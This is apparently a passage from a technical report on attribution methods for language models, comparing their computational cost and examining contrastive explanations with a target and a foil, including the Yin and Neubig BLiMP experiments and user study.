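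|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 201 | 3 | 2,001 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 15,000 | 150 | 150,000 | 150 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 1,001 | 101 | 101 |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{1000}$ | $2^{1000}$ | $2^{100}$ | $2^{100}$ |

The usual claim that gradient methods need less computation than perturbation methods holds best for the long prompt with the whole answer treated as one number. In that case, leave-one-out needs over 300 times as much computation as gradient × input. If the user wants scores for each answer token, that ratio falls to five, and Integrated Gradients needs 15 times as much computation as leave-one-out. With the short prompt and long answer, even gradient × input needs about 20 times as much computation as leave-one-out.

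More generally, if the user explains $T$ output tokens separately, leave-one-out is cheaper than gradient × input when

$$n < 2T,$$

and cheaper than Integrated Gradients with $K$ steps when

$$n < 3KT.$$

For a classifier, $T$ is 1, so leave-one-out needs less computation than 50-step Integrated Gradients for any text shorter than 150 tokens, including many reviews and most single sentences. The claim can fail even for classification, the task that researchers designed most of these methods for.

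The amount of computation depends more on how many output tokens the user wants to explain than on the length of the answer. Inseq lets users restrict the attribution to a span, such as one mistranslated pronoun. Explaining only that pronoun reduces the work for gradient × input from 100 backward passes to one, but leave-one-out still needs all 1,000 altered prompts. Adding a foil can increase the number of backward passes, but it also leaves the number of altered prompts unchanged.

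Leave-one-out loses some of its advantage if the user also wants to know how earlier answer tokens influenced later ones. Gradients include those scores without extra passes, while leave-one-out has to remove the answer tokens too. With the short prompt, this raises the number of passes for leave-one-out from 101 to 1,100, which is still fewer than the 2,001 for gradient × input.

The counts for leave-one-out are also valid only if the user can read the probabilities of a fixed answer. If the provider returns only text, the user would have to generate a new answer for every altered prompt and compare the answers. For the 1,000-token prompt, the user would pay for about 1.1 million tokens to explain a single answer.

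### Changing the backward pass

AttnLRP gets LRP scores for a transformer at about the price of gradient × input. The original description of LRP suggests a special program that passes relevance down layer by layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* describes a simpler procedure, which works because relevance can be written as a number's value times a modified gradient:

1. Run the model forward as usual.
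2. Start the backward pass from the number to explain.
3. At certain operations, replace the ordinary gradient with one that follows the LRP rule.
4. At the embeddings, multiply each number by its modified gradient and add up the results for each token.

The replacement in step 3 is easiest to see for an activation function, which changes each number in a layer separately. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the LRP rule for this case, which passes the relevance through unchanged. If the function turns $z$ into $a(z)$, the relevance before and after it has to be equal, so

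$$z \cdot \tilde g_{\text{in}} = a(z) \cdot \tilde g_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \tilde g_{\text{in}} = \frac{a(z)}{z}\, \tilde g_{\text{out}}.$$

The program multiplies by the ratio $a(z)/z$ instead of the derivative $a'(z)$. The two are equal for ReLU. For SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, the derivative at $z = 1$ is 0.93 and the ratio is 0.73.

Attention needs another change because it multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the vectors they apply to. Ordinary gradient × input assigns the full product to each factor, which is why it gave a total of 2 for $f = x_1 x_2$ when both inputs were 1. AttnLRP instead gives each factor half of the relevance. It also has a separate rule for normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network.

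*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses the same approach for forecasting models, describes the result as equivalent to a common LRP variant up to a rescaling in each layer. The approach takes one forward and one backward pass.

AttnLRP takes extra programming and relaxes the requirement that total relevance stay the same in every layer, so its scores don't necessarily add up to the number being explained. It still needs a backward pass for each output token that the user explains separately.

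*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reduces the number of passes by copying the internal states several times and sending a different target back through each copy. With $B$ copies, 100 targets take about $100/B$ backward passes. The total amount of arithmetic stays the same, but a GPU can do more of it at once.

### Running the model on fewer altered texts

Leave-one-out repeats much of the same work for every altered prompt. If the model processes text from left to right and the user removes token 800, the internal states for the first 799 tokens stay the same, so the program can reuse them and start from token 801 without losing accuracy. For the prompt of 1,000 tokens and the answer of 100, an average run then processes about 600 tokens instead of 1,100, which saves 45 percent.

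*AttriBoT* (2024) combines this trick with two others that do affect the scores. One uses a smaller model as a stand-in, which works to the extent that both models rely on the same parts of the text. The other tests large units first, then smaller ones within them. If a prompt has ten paragraphs of four sentences each, a user can remove each paragraph in turn and then each sentence of the two paragraphs that mattered most. This takes 18 altered prompts instead of 40, but it can miss an important sentence if another paragraph repeats the same fact.

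*ContextCite* (2024) uses a linear model over sentences, much like LIME. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, and do this for several different selections.
3. For each shortened context, use forced decoding to read the probability $p$ of the original response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
4. Convert $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, since $p$ itself is tiny for a long response.
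5. Fit a linear model with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and use the coefficients as scores.

The conversion in step 4 makes small probabilities manageable. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of 0.000027, which the conversion turns into −10.5.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* tested this approach with 32 to 256 shortened contexts per example. For a 1,000-token prompt, 32 forward passes are far fewer than the 1,000 needed to remove each token in turn. But much of this reduction comes from scoring sentences instead of tokens. If the prompt has 40 sentences, removing each in turn takes only 40 passes.

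The penalty matters more with 400 sentences, when 32 or 64 passes can still be enough if only a few sentences affect the response. Random removal also handles repeated facts better than removing one sentence at a time. If two sentences contain the same fact, some of the shortened contexts lack both, so the linear model can give each some credit. The method assumes that few sentences matter and that their effects roughly add up, and it can't identify the important word within a sentence.

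### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

ContextCite has to start again for every new response. AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns once how to predict the effects of removal from attention weights. The idea is that some attention units follow the information a model uses, while others attend to apparently unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each attention unit $h$ in layer $l$ its own learned coefficient $\theta_{lh}$:

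$$S_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

Here $a_{lh}(i)$ is the total attention from the response to source $i$, averaged over the response tokens. A source can be a token, a sentence or another part of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 learns only 1,024 coefficients.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and ran the model on each one 32 times, blocking a random selection of tokens each time. They chose the coefficients so that the total score of the unblocked tokens would correlate as closely as possible with the response's probability after the conversion in step 4 above. Scoring a new response then requires no altered texts, because the scores use attention weights that the model has already computed or that a program can recompute from stored internal states.

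Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes. This is offset after about 2,000 explanations if the alternative is a method that runs the model on 32 altered texts per explanation. If the alternative is a single backward pass, which takes as much computation as two to four forward passes, it is offset after 16,000 to 32,000 explanations. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the specific task, so users may need to train AT2 only once per model. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 also needs access to the model's internals.

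### Looking for interactions without testing them all

The amount of computation rises again if the user wants to know which tokens matter together. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens and more than 166 million groups of three, so testing every group quickly becomes impossible.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids the search by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It treats the model's output as a function of which tokens are present and writes this function as a sum of simple terms, one for each possible group of tokens. Take the film review in which either "great" or "love" is enough for a positive label. If $g$ and $l$ are 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is missing, the output is

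$$f = \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 (-1)^{g} - \tfrac14 (-1)^{l} - \tfrac14 (-1)^{g+l}.$$

The last term is the interaction. Adding 1,000 irrelevant words to the review would raise the number of possible terms beyond $2^{1000}$, but only these four would have nonzero coefficients.

SPEX chooses its masks in advance, in patterns that show which terms are present. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which can recover a damaged message if only a few of its symbols are wrong. This lets SPEX handle over 1,000 features. But it can fail if the output depends on many interactions, and its developers acknowledge that it may still need too many model runs for many uses.

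*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs further. It fits decision trees to the language model's outputs for masked texts and looks for interactions in the trees, which take much less computation to run than the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that ProxySPEX needs a tenth of the language-model calls for similar faithfulness, but notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The trees add another approximation, since any interaction they don't capture cannot appear in the explanation.

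Neither method saves computation compared with leave-one-out. They make sense for users who already suspect that single-token scores miss something, for example when a question requires the model to combine facts from two documents.

### Measured run times

Pass counts leave out memory traffic, waiting times and software quality, so measured times are a useful check. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B on an A800 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory to summarise 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens each. The summaries could have up to 512 tokens each.

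The MACS paper compares its method with AtMan, AttnLRP and attention rollout. MACS takes the strongest attention to each input token in every layer and multiplies these values across the layers. AtMan weakens the attention to one input token at a time and measures the effect, so it needs about as many runs as leave-one-out.

| Method | Peak memory (MB) | Increase | Tokens per second | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
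| No explanation | 16,088 | – | 7.46 | – |
| MACS | 17,998 | 12% | 5.69 | 24% |
| AttnLRP | 24,112 | 50% | 3.49 | 53% |
| Attention rollout | 42,649 | 165% | 3.04 | 59% |
| AtMan | 16,253 | 1% | 1.66 | 78% |

The memory increases in this table differ from the published figures of 33 percent for AttnLRP and 62 percent for rollout. Lan and colleagues apparently divided the extra memory by total memory use with the explanation instead of total memory use without it.

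The measurements fit the pass counts well. AtMan needs almost no additional memory because it has no backward pass, but it is slow because it runs the model many times. AttnLRP is faster but has to store the internal states. Rollout runs out of memory on long articles, as expected, because it multiplies whole tables of attention weights.

The figures for rollout and AtMan are too favourable because they cover only the articles that these methods finished. The comparison with AttnLRP favours MACS because it requires scores for every token of the summary, the case in which a method with a backward pass needs the most computation. AttnLRP added about 0.15 seconds per output token, so explaining a whole summary as one number would probably have added less than a second. The speed without explanations, 7.46 tokens per second, also seems low for this GPU. On a faster system, the same extra work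 would cause a larger percentage slowdown.

The timings for AT2 are impressive but leave out some of the computation. On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 and about an eighth as long as a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. These timings don't include the 64,000 training passes, and they apply only if the internal states from generating the response are still available. Someone who wants to explain an old response has to run the model on it again first.

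In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) likewise measured only the time per explanation. They trained a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores from the internal states of BERT-type classifiers. For short sentences and a model with 110 million parameters, PLEX took 0.52 seconds, while LIME and SHAP took 5.67 seconds with 256 altered sentences. The researchers first spent one to three hours computing LIME or SHAP scores as training data and about six hours training the network. PLEX saves 5.15 seconds per explanation, so it makes up for this preparation time after roughly 5,000 to 6,300 explanations.

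Rahulamathavan and colleagues report larger savings partly because they let LIME and SHAP use thousands of altered sentences. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with sentence length. Rahulamathavan and colleagues write that this is also true of LIME and SHAP, but with a fixed number of altered sentences, a longer text only makes each run somewhat slower.

Processing several texts or targets at once can shorten the waiting time, but mainly for short texts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* measured this on an A100 GPU with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. It traced relevance between internal states, which takes more work than scoring input tokens. For 63 tokens, handling 16 targets at once reduced the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. For 1,508 tokens, the time fell from 6.23 seconds to 2.67 with eight targets but rose to 3.45 with 16, while memory use grew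 from 89 to 1,290 megabytes. A long text already keeps the GPU busy, leaving little spare capacity for processing more targets at the same time.

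## Which methods can explain why one output was chosen over another?

Most token attribution methods can explain why a model chose one output over another, because they can explain the difference between two logits as easily as a single logit. Raw attention weights are an exception, because they are the same for every pair of outputs. Some ordinary explanations are already contrastive, even though the user never named an alternative output.

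*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates contrastive explanation with a hiring decision. A relevant degree may help explain why a company hired someone, but it can't explain why the company preferred that person to another applicant with the same degree.

A contrastive explanation leaves the input unchanged, unlike a counterfactual one, but researchers don't always separate the two. In *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021), Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues edit a text until its label changes and call the result a contrastive explanation. In their example, a classifier labeled the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology, and replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the label to business. That is a counterfactual explanation as this report uses the term. *Contrastive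 Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses "contrastive" for explanations of an image classifier's output that don't require changing the image.

### Contrastive versions of three methods

Yin and Neubig adapted three methods to language models by replacing the target's output with the difference between target and foil. With $z_t$ and $z_f$ for the two logits, the contrastive gradient norm is

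$$S_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial (z_t - z_f)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1,$$

contrastive gradient × input is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial (z_t - z_f)}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i,$$

and contrastive leave-one-out, which they call contrastive input erasure, is

$$S_i = \big[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\setminus i})\big].$$

The next table shows contrastive gradient × input scores for the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". All the scores are invented, and those for "barking" are the same as at the start.

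| | Can | you | stop | the | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| crying | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| walking | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| **barking, not crying** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.00 |
| **barking, not walking** | 0.01 | 0.00 | **0.14** | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The word "from" supports all three verbs equally, so it cancels out, leaving "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

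A token can have a positive contrastive score without making the foil less likely. Yin and Neubig describe contrastive erasure as measuring how much removing a token makes the foil more likely and the target less likely. But if removing "dog" lowers the logit of the target "barking" by 3 and that of the foil "crying" by 1, the score is 2, even though "dog" supported both verbs.

### When subtraction works

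Any method that can explain a freely chosen number can explain $z_t - z_f$. If the method is also linear in that number, the result equals the difference between two ordinary explanations:

$$S_i(z_t - z_f) = S_i(z_t) - S_i(z_f)$$

Gradient × input is linear, which is why one row of the table could be subtracted from another. Leave-one-out is also linear, because it only adds and subtracts model outputs. Integrated Gradients is linear if both explanations use the same baseline and steps. Its contrastive scores add up to the change in the logit difference from the baseline to the full prompt. If the model favours "walking" by 1 at the baseline and "barking" by 2 after the full prompt, the scores add up to 3.

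When attribution scores are gradient norms, the contrastive score generally doesn't equal the difference between the ordinary scores for the target and foil. Suppose the gradients of target and foil for one token are $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. Both have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the ordinary scores gives zero, but the difference between the gradients is $(1, -1)$, which has an L1 norm of 2. The contrastive gradient norm therefore detects an influence that subtraction misses, but it has no sign, so it can't show which output the token favours.

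This affects a study of gender bias by Sarti and colleagues, which examined how a translation model handled the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she", in short sentences with 49 different occupations. They scored the Turkish words once for "she" and once for "he", and compared the results. The change in the pronoun's probability correlated with the share of women in each occupation (−0.44), but the change in the occupation word's gradient × input score did not (−0.01). Their version of gradient × input takes a norm for each token, so the comparison subtracts one norm from another and could have missed an influence of the occupation that a signed contrast would have shown.

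**Shapley values** are linear because the formula multiplies the model's outputs by fixed weights. KernelSHAP is linear too, as long as it uses the same masks for the target and the foil.

**LIME** would be linear if it used the same masks and no penalty term, but the usual penalty breaks this linearity by pulling coefficients towards zero. If the penalty moves each coefficient by 0.1 and stops at zero, a word with an unpenalised coefficient of 0.08 for "barking" and −0.08 for "crying" gets zero in both separate explanations. For the logit difference, the word's coefficient is 0.16 before the penalty and 0.06 after it. Fitting LIME directly to the difference is therefore better than subtracting two finished explanations.

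**Anchors** looks for a few words that, when kept, leave the prediction the same in nearly all altered versions of the text. It explains a decision rather than a number, and its explanations are lists of words, which can't be subtracted from each other. A user can still get a contrastive explanation, though without scores, by changing the decision to "does 'barking' score higher than 'crying'?" and searching for words that keep the answer at yes.

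**LRP** is linear in its starting relevance, because the shares in the lower layers don't depend on the target. In the last layer, however, the result can depend on whether we subtract the foil's explanation from the target's or explain the logit difference directly. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to the target's logit, and 1 and 2 to the foil's. With the basic rule, both methods give the neurons 2 and −1. With a rule that doubles positive contributions, subtracting the explanations still gives 2 and −1, but explaining the difference directly gives about 1.33 and −0.33. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* avoids the choice by propagating the logit difference back in a single pass.

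**Attention weights** are the same whether the output being explained is "barking" or "crying", so subtracting one set from the other gives zero for every token. Attention rollout has the same problem. Multiplying the weights by their gradients solves it, because the gradients depend on which output is being explained.

| Method | Can explain a logit difference | Equals the difference between two explanations |
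|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | yes, without direction | no |
| Gradient × input | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes, with the same baseline and steps |
| LRP | yes | yes, with the basic rule in the last layer |
| Leave-one-out | yes | yes |
| LIME | yes | not with the usual penalty |
| Exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP | yes | yes, with the same masks |
| Anchors | only which output scores higher | no |
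| Attention weights, rollout | no | – |

### Explanations that are contrastive without a named foil

Explaining a log-probability instead of a logit already brings in every alternative. Since $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k p_k\, \frac{\partial (z_t - z_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

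The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. So the gradient of the log-probability is an average of the contrasts with every item in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each item.

Suppose the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.5, "walking" 0.3 and "crying" 0.2. Gradient × input for the log-probability of "barking" then gives "stop" a score of $0.3 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.046$, "dog" 0.039 and "from" zero, whereas "from" had the highest score for the logit alone. A user with no particular foil in mind can therefore remove much of the shared evidence by using log-probabilities instead of logits. However, these scores average over the alternatives, so they don't show that "dog" mainly counts against "crying" and "stop" against "walking".

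The gradient of the probability itself is the same expression multiplied by $p_t$, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives this formula for image classifiers, and *ECSEL* (2026) derives it for classifiers built from explicit equations. According to *ECSEL*, a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the weighted average change in logits over all classes.

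Explaining a model's probabilities can give different results from explaining its logits. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated experiments on image classifiers from a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang. One experiment used bird photos for which the model gave its second choice a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that supported a given species. The second choice's average probability relative to the first choice rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the regions were found by explaining its logit, and to 0.76 when they were found by explaining its probability. These numbers closely matched the original paper's, though the heat maps looked different.

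The equation doesn't hold for leave-one-out, because removing a token can change the probabilities drastically. "Can you stop the dog" could end with a question mark, while "Can you stop the dog from" almost certainly can't. Suppose the question mark has a probability of 0.001, and removing "from" raises its logit by 8 and leaves the others unchanged. The weighted average of the contrasts is $0.001 \times 8 = 0.008$, but the log-probability of "barking" falls by 1.38. Leave-one-out would still give "from" a high score, and the user has to name a foil to remove that score.

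With only two classes, explaining the probability is always contrastive. Dividing the softmax formula by $e^{z_t}$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_t - z_f)}},$$

which depends on nothing but the logit difference. "Why positive?" and "why positive instead of negative?" are then the same question. For gradient × input, the scores for the probability are the contrastive scores multiplied by $p_t(1 - p_t)$, or 0.08 for the comedy review with its probability of 0.91. Leave-one-out also ranks the tokens in the same order for the probability as for the logit difference. Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients combine results from several inputs, so their rankings can change.

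Gradient × input is not contrastive when it explains the logit of "positive" alone. Whether it is contrastive depends on which output number it explains, so labelling the method "contrastive" in a survey table would be misleading.

### Contrast as a setting

In the Inseq library, users get a contrastive explanation by choosing which number to explain. By default, Inseq explains the probability of the generated token. For contrasts, its documentation page *Step Functions* lists `contrast_logits_diff` and `contrast_prob_diff`, which subtract the foil's logit or probability from the target's.

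The documentation connects both functions with Yin and Neubig, but they answer different questions. Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.60 and "crying" 0.01:

| Token removed | barking | crying | Score from probabilities | Score from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.01 | – | – |
| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.0083 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Removing token A makes "crying" four times as likely and leaves "barking" unchanged. Removing token B lowers both probabilities by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The difference in probabilities still ranks B above A. If the foil is unlikely, this score mostly explains the target's own probability, so the logit difference is better.

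A user who can see probabilities but not logits can still compute the logit difference, because $\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$. This requires the foil's probability, and some providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

Inseq's documentation demonstrates `contrast_prob_diff` with the sentence "I said hi to the manager". An Italian translation can use the masculine article "il" or the feminine "la", and the scores show that the word "manager" most influenced the model's preference for "il". Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* describes "il" as 70% more likely, which presumably means 70 percentage points, since the function subtracts probabilities.

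The library also uses "contrast" when it compares inputs. If the user supplies a second source text but no foil, the same functions compare the probability or logit of one token under the two texts. The result depends on what changed in the input, so it doesn't explain a choice between outputs.

### Isolating the contrast inside the model

Jacovi and colleagues look for the contrast in the model's internal representation of the text. In the last step of a classifier, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the representation and $w_k$ a list of weights for that class. The logit difference is therefore

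$$z_t - z_f = (w_t - w_f) \cdot h = u \cdot h,$$

and only the part of $h$ that points along $u$ matters to it. They keep that part and discard the rest with the projection

$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h.$$

If $w_t = (3, 1)$, $w_f = (1, 1)$ and $h = (2, 5)$, the logits are 11 and 7. Since $u = (2, 0)$, the projection keeps the 2 and drops the 5. The logits become 6 and 2, and their difference is still 4. Jacovi and colleagues write in a footnote that discarding the other directions leaves the two logits unchanged, but in general only their difference stays the same.

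To score a token, they mask it and measure the change in the target's share of the two probabilities:

$$S_i = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} - \frac{q_t}{q_t + q_f}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after masking. Each share depends only on the logit difference, as a two-class probability does. The projection doesn't change that difference, so it doesn't affect this score. For single tokens, the method gives words the same ranking as contrastive leave-one-out if both remove tokens in the same way.

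The token scores therefore also require less access to the model than the method seems to need. Chemmengath and colleagues say that the method isn't black-box because it uses the model's second-to-last layer. The projection does use that layer, but a user can compute the token scores from two probabilities. The method can also remove a whole concept, such as gender, from the representation, and this use does require access to internal states.

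Jacovi and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a model from 2019, using a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They planted a cue in the data so that the second sentence in each pair began with "Indeed," if it followed from the first ("entailment") and with "Though," if it contradicted the first or was neutral. For predictions of "neutral", masking the cue had an average effect of 0.101 when the foil was "entailment" and only 0.002 when it was "contradiction". This is correct because the cue doesn't distinguish neutral sentences from contradictory ones. When they planted cues for each of the three labels in turn, the method was right about whether the cue should be the most important word in 96 to 98 percent of tests. Planted cues are easier to find than natural ones because the evidence is in a single word.

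In the original data, sentence pairs that share many words are usually examples of entailment. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from the representation, the share of "entailment" fell by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradiction". The model apparently used overlap to choose "entailment" over "neutral", but hardly at all to choose it over "contradiction". A score without a foil could not have shown this difference.

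They also examined a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies. For people it labelled as paralegals, masking names and pronouns reduced that label's share by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". In the data, 9 percent of paralegals and 62 percent of attorneys are men. Removing gender from the representation had an effect of 80 points against "attorney", but this deletes every direction that a simple classifier can use to predict gender and may also delete related information. Masking therefore gives a safer estimate of how much the model relies on names and pronouns.

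When Jacovi and colleagues looked at wrong predictions for sentence pairs, an explanation without a foil usually highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations. They suggest that the explanation without a foil may have contained a hidden contrast. The formula for log-probabilities makes this plausible, because a single likely alternative can dominate the average.

### Foils of several tokens

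A foil such as "making noise" has more than one token, so there is no single logit to subtract. Users can instead subtract the log-probabilities of the two whole continuations:

$$\log P(y_t \mid x) - \log P(y_f \mid x)$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the log-probability of a whole output, summed over its tokens. A linear method can explain two outputs separately in this way and subtract the attributions. Summing logits instead would not work, because the softmax denominators cancel only when comparing single tokens at the same position. Once the two outputs differ, the model computes each later token from different preceding text, so the denominators differ too.

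Tokens that the continuations share at the start cancel out, so to compare "making noise" with "making trouble", one can add "making" to the prompt and contrast "noise" with "trouble". Inseq compares tokens in order by default, so if the target is "barking loudly" and the foil is "making noise loudly", it would pair "loudly" with "noise". Users have to specify the alignment themselves to compare the two uses of "loudly".

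*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains the score of a chosen passage of one or more tokens in a stored response. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with all the source tokens masked, then divides the change in the passage's score among those tokens. The sign of a token's score shows whether it counts for or against the passage, but the method doesn't compare the passage with an alternative. Its definition still allows users to make that comparison by running it on a target and a foil with the same masked prompt and subtracting the foil's token scores from the target's. The results add up to the change in the difference between the target's and foil's scores.

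*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* contrasts single tokens to explain failures in long outputs. The target is the first token where the model leaves a correct path, and the foil is a token that must return the model to that path when it replaces the target. This works only if the failure starts at a single token. The researchers leave contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps to future work.

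### The cost of many foils

Yin and Neubig also compared each target with 10,000 foils to see which foils GPT-2 ruled out using similar evidence. They chose common words as targets and used 500 sentences for each. They used only the two gradient methods, citing the computational complexity of erasure.

However, leave-one-out can need fewer passes than gradient methods when there are many foils. One forward pass returns the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so leave-one-out can use the same altered texts for all 10,000 foils, while gradient methods normally need a new backward pass for each foil. The next table gives the computation for a 30-token sentence, again in forward passes, with a backward pass counted as two.

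| Method | 1 foil | 10 foils | 10,000 foils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 21 | 20,001 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 1,050 | 1,000,050 |
| Leave-one-out | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 foils, gradient × input needs about 645 times as much computation as leave-one-out. For one target and 500 such sentences, leave-one-out takes 15,500 forward passes, while the gradient methods take 5 million backward passes. Yin and Neubig's reason would make sense if their program reran the altered texts for every foil, because leave-one-out would then need 310,000 forward passes per sentence. They are right that long inputs make erasure computationally demanding, but a large number of single-token foils does not.

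The comparison changes when foils are several tokens long, because the model has to process each continuation separately. If every foil gets its own run, 10,000 foils take about 310,000 forward passes with leave-one-out and the equivalent of 30,000 with gradient × input.

Gradient × input can also avoid most of the backward passes for single-token foils. Forward-mode differentiation follows a small change in one token's embedding through the network to all the logits at once. One run per token, or 30 for this sentence, gives the gradient × input scores for the entire vocabulary. Each run takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. This shortcut doesn't work for the gradient norm, which depends on the separate effect of every number in the embedding.

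## Do contrastive explanations tell people more than ordinary ones?

Contrastive explanations can reveal evidence that ordinary ones don't, but the measured benefit to people is small. In a 2022 test by Yin and Neubig, participants correctly predicted a model's output about 1.5 percentage points more often with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones. Contrastive explanations seem to help most when a model chooses between similar outputs, and only if someone can name a suitable alternative to the model's choice.

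### Finding the grammatical evidence

Yin and Neubig first tested whether attribution scores pick out the word that should decide a grammatical choice. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ minimally, with only one sentence in each pair acceptable. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is acceptable and "Katherine can't help himself" is not. The target is "herself", the foil is "himself", and the evidence is "Katherine".

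They ran the test on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar open model with 2.7 billion parameters. One of their measures is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the evidence gets the highest score in the sentence, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third. The table averages their published results over 11 types of sentence pair:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
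|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Contrastive explanations improved every average, but contrastive gradient × input did no better than random scores on GPT-Neo. Random scores do well here because the inputs are short. For example, in "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the model's only input is "Jeffrey" when it predicts either "hasn't" or "haven't".

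Contrast usually helped more when the evidence was further from the prediction. For sentences like the one about Katherine, it raised GPT-2's leave-one-out result from 0.76 to 0.96. It lowered scores for sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the foil is "mice" and the evidence, "this", comes right before the target. There, gradient × input fell from 0.98 to 0.51 and leave-one-out from 0.63 to 0.35.

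Ordinary gradient × input usually favours the last token, so the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. Random scores reached 0.44 on these sentences, so contrastive leave-one-out did worse than chance.

The test also assumes that the models follow the grammar rule. If GPT-2 chose "herself" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would get a low mark. The results are therefore better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

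### Predicting what GPT-2 would write

In their user study, Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help people predict a model's choices. They showed 10 graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence, two possible next words and, in most cases, an explanation of GPT-2's choice. The students guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred and said whether the explanation had helped.

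Half of the 20 word pairs, such as "herself" and "himself", came from BLiMP. The others, such as "wine" and "grape", were pairs that GPT-2 often confused. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 pairs, which gives 4,000 judgments. GPT-2 had picked the word in the original text in exactly half of the examples, so always guessing that word would have been right only half the time.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
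|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

The percentages are consistent with 800 judgments per row, so contrast added 13 correct guesses for gradient × input and 12 for leave-one-out. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than either gain. Yin and Neubig used a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs, and estimated the effect at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, exactly at their threshold for significance.

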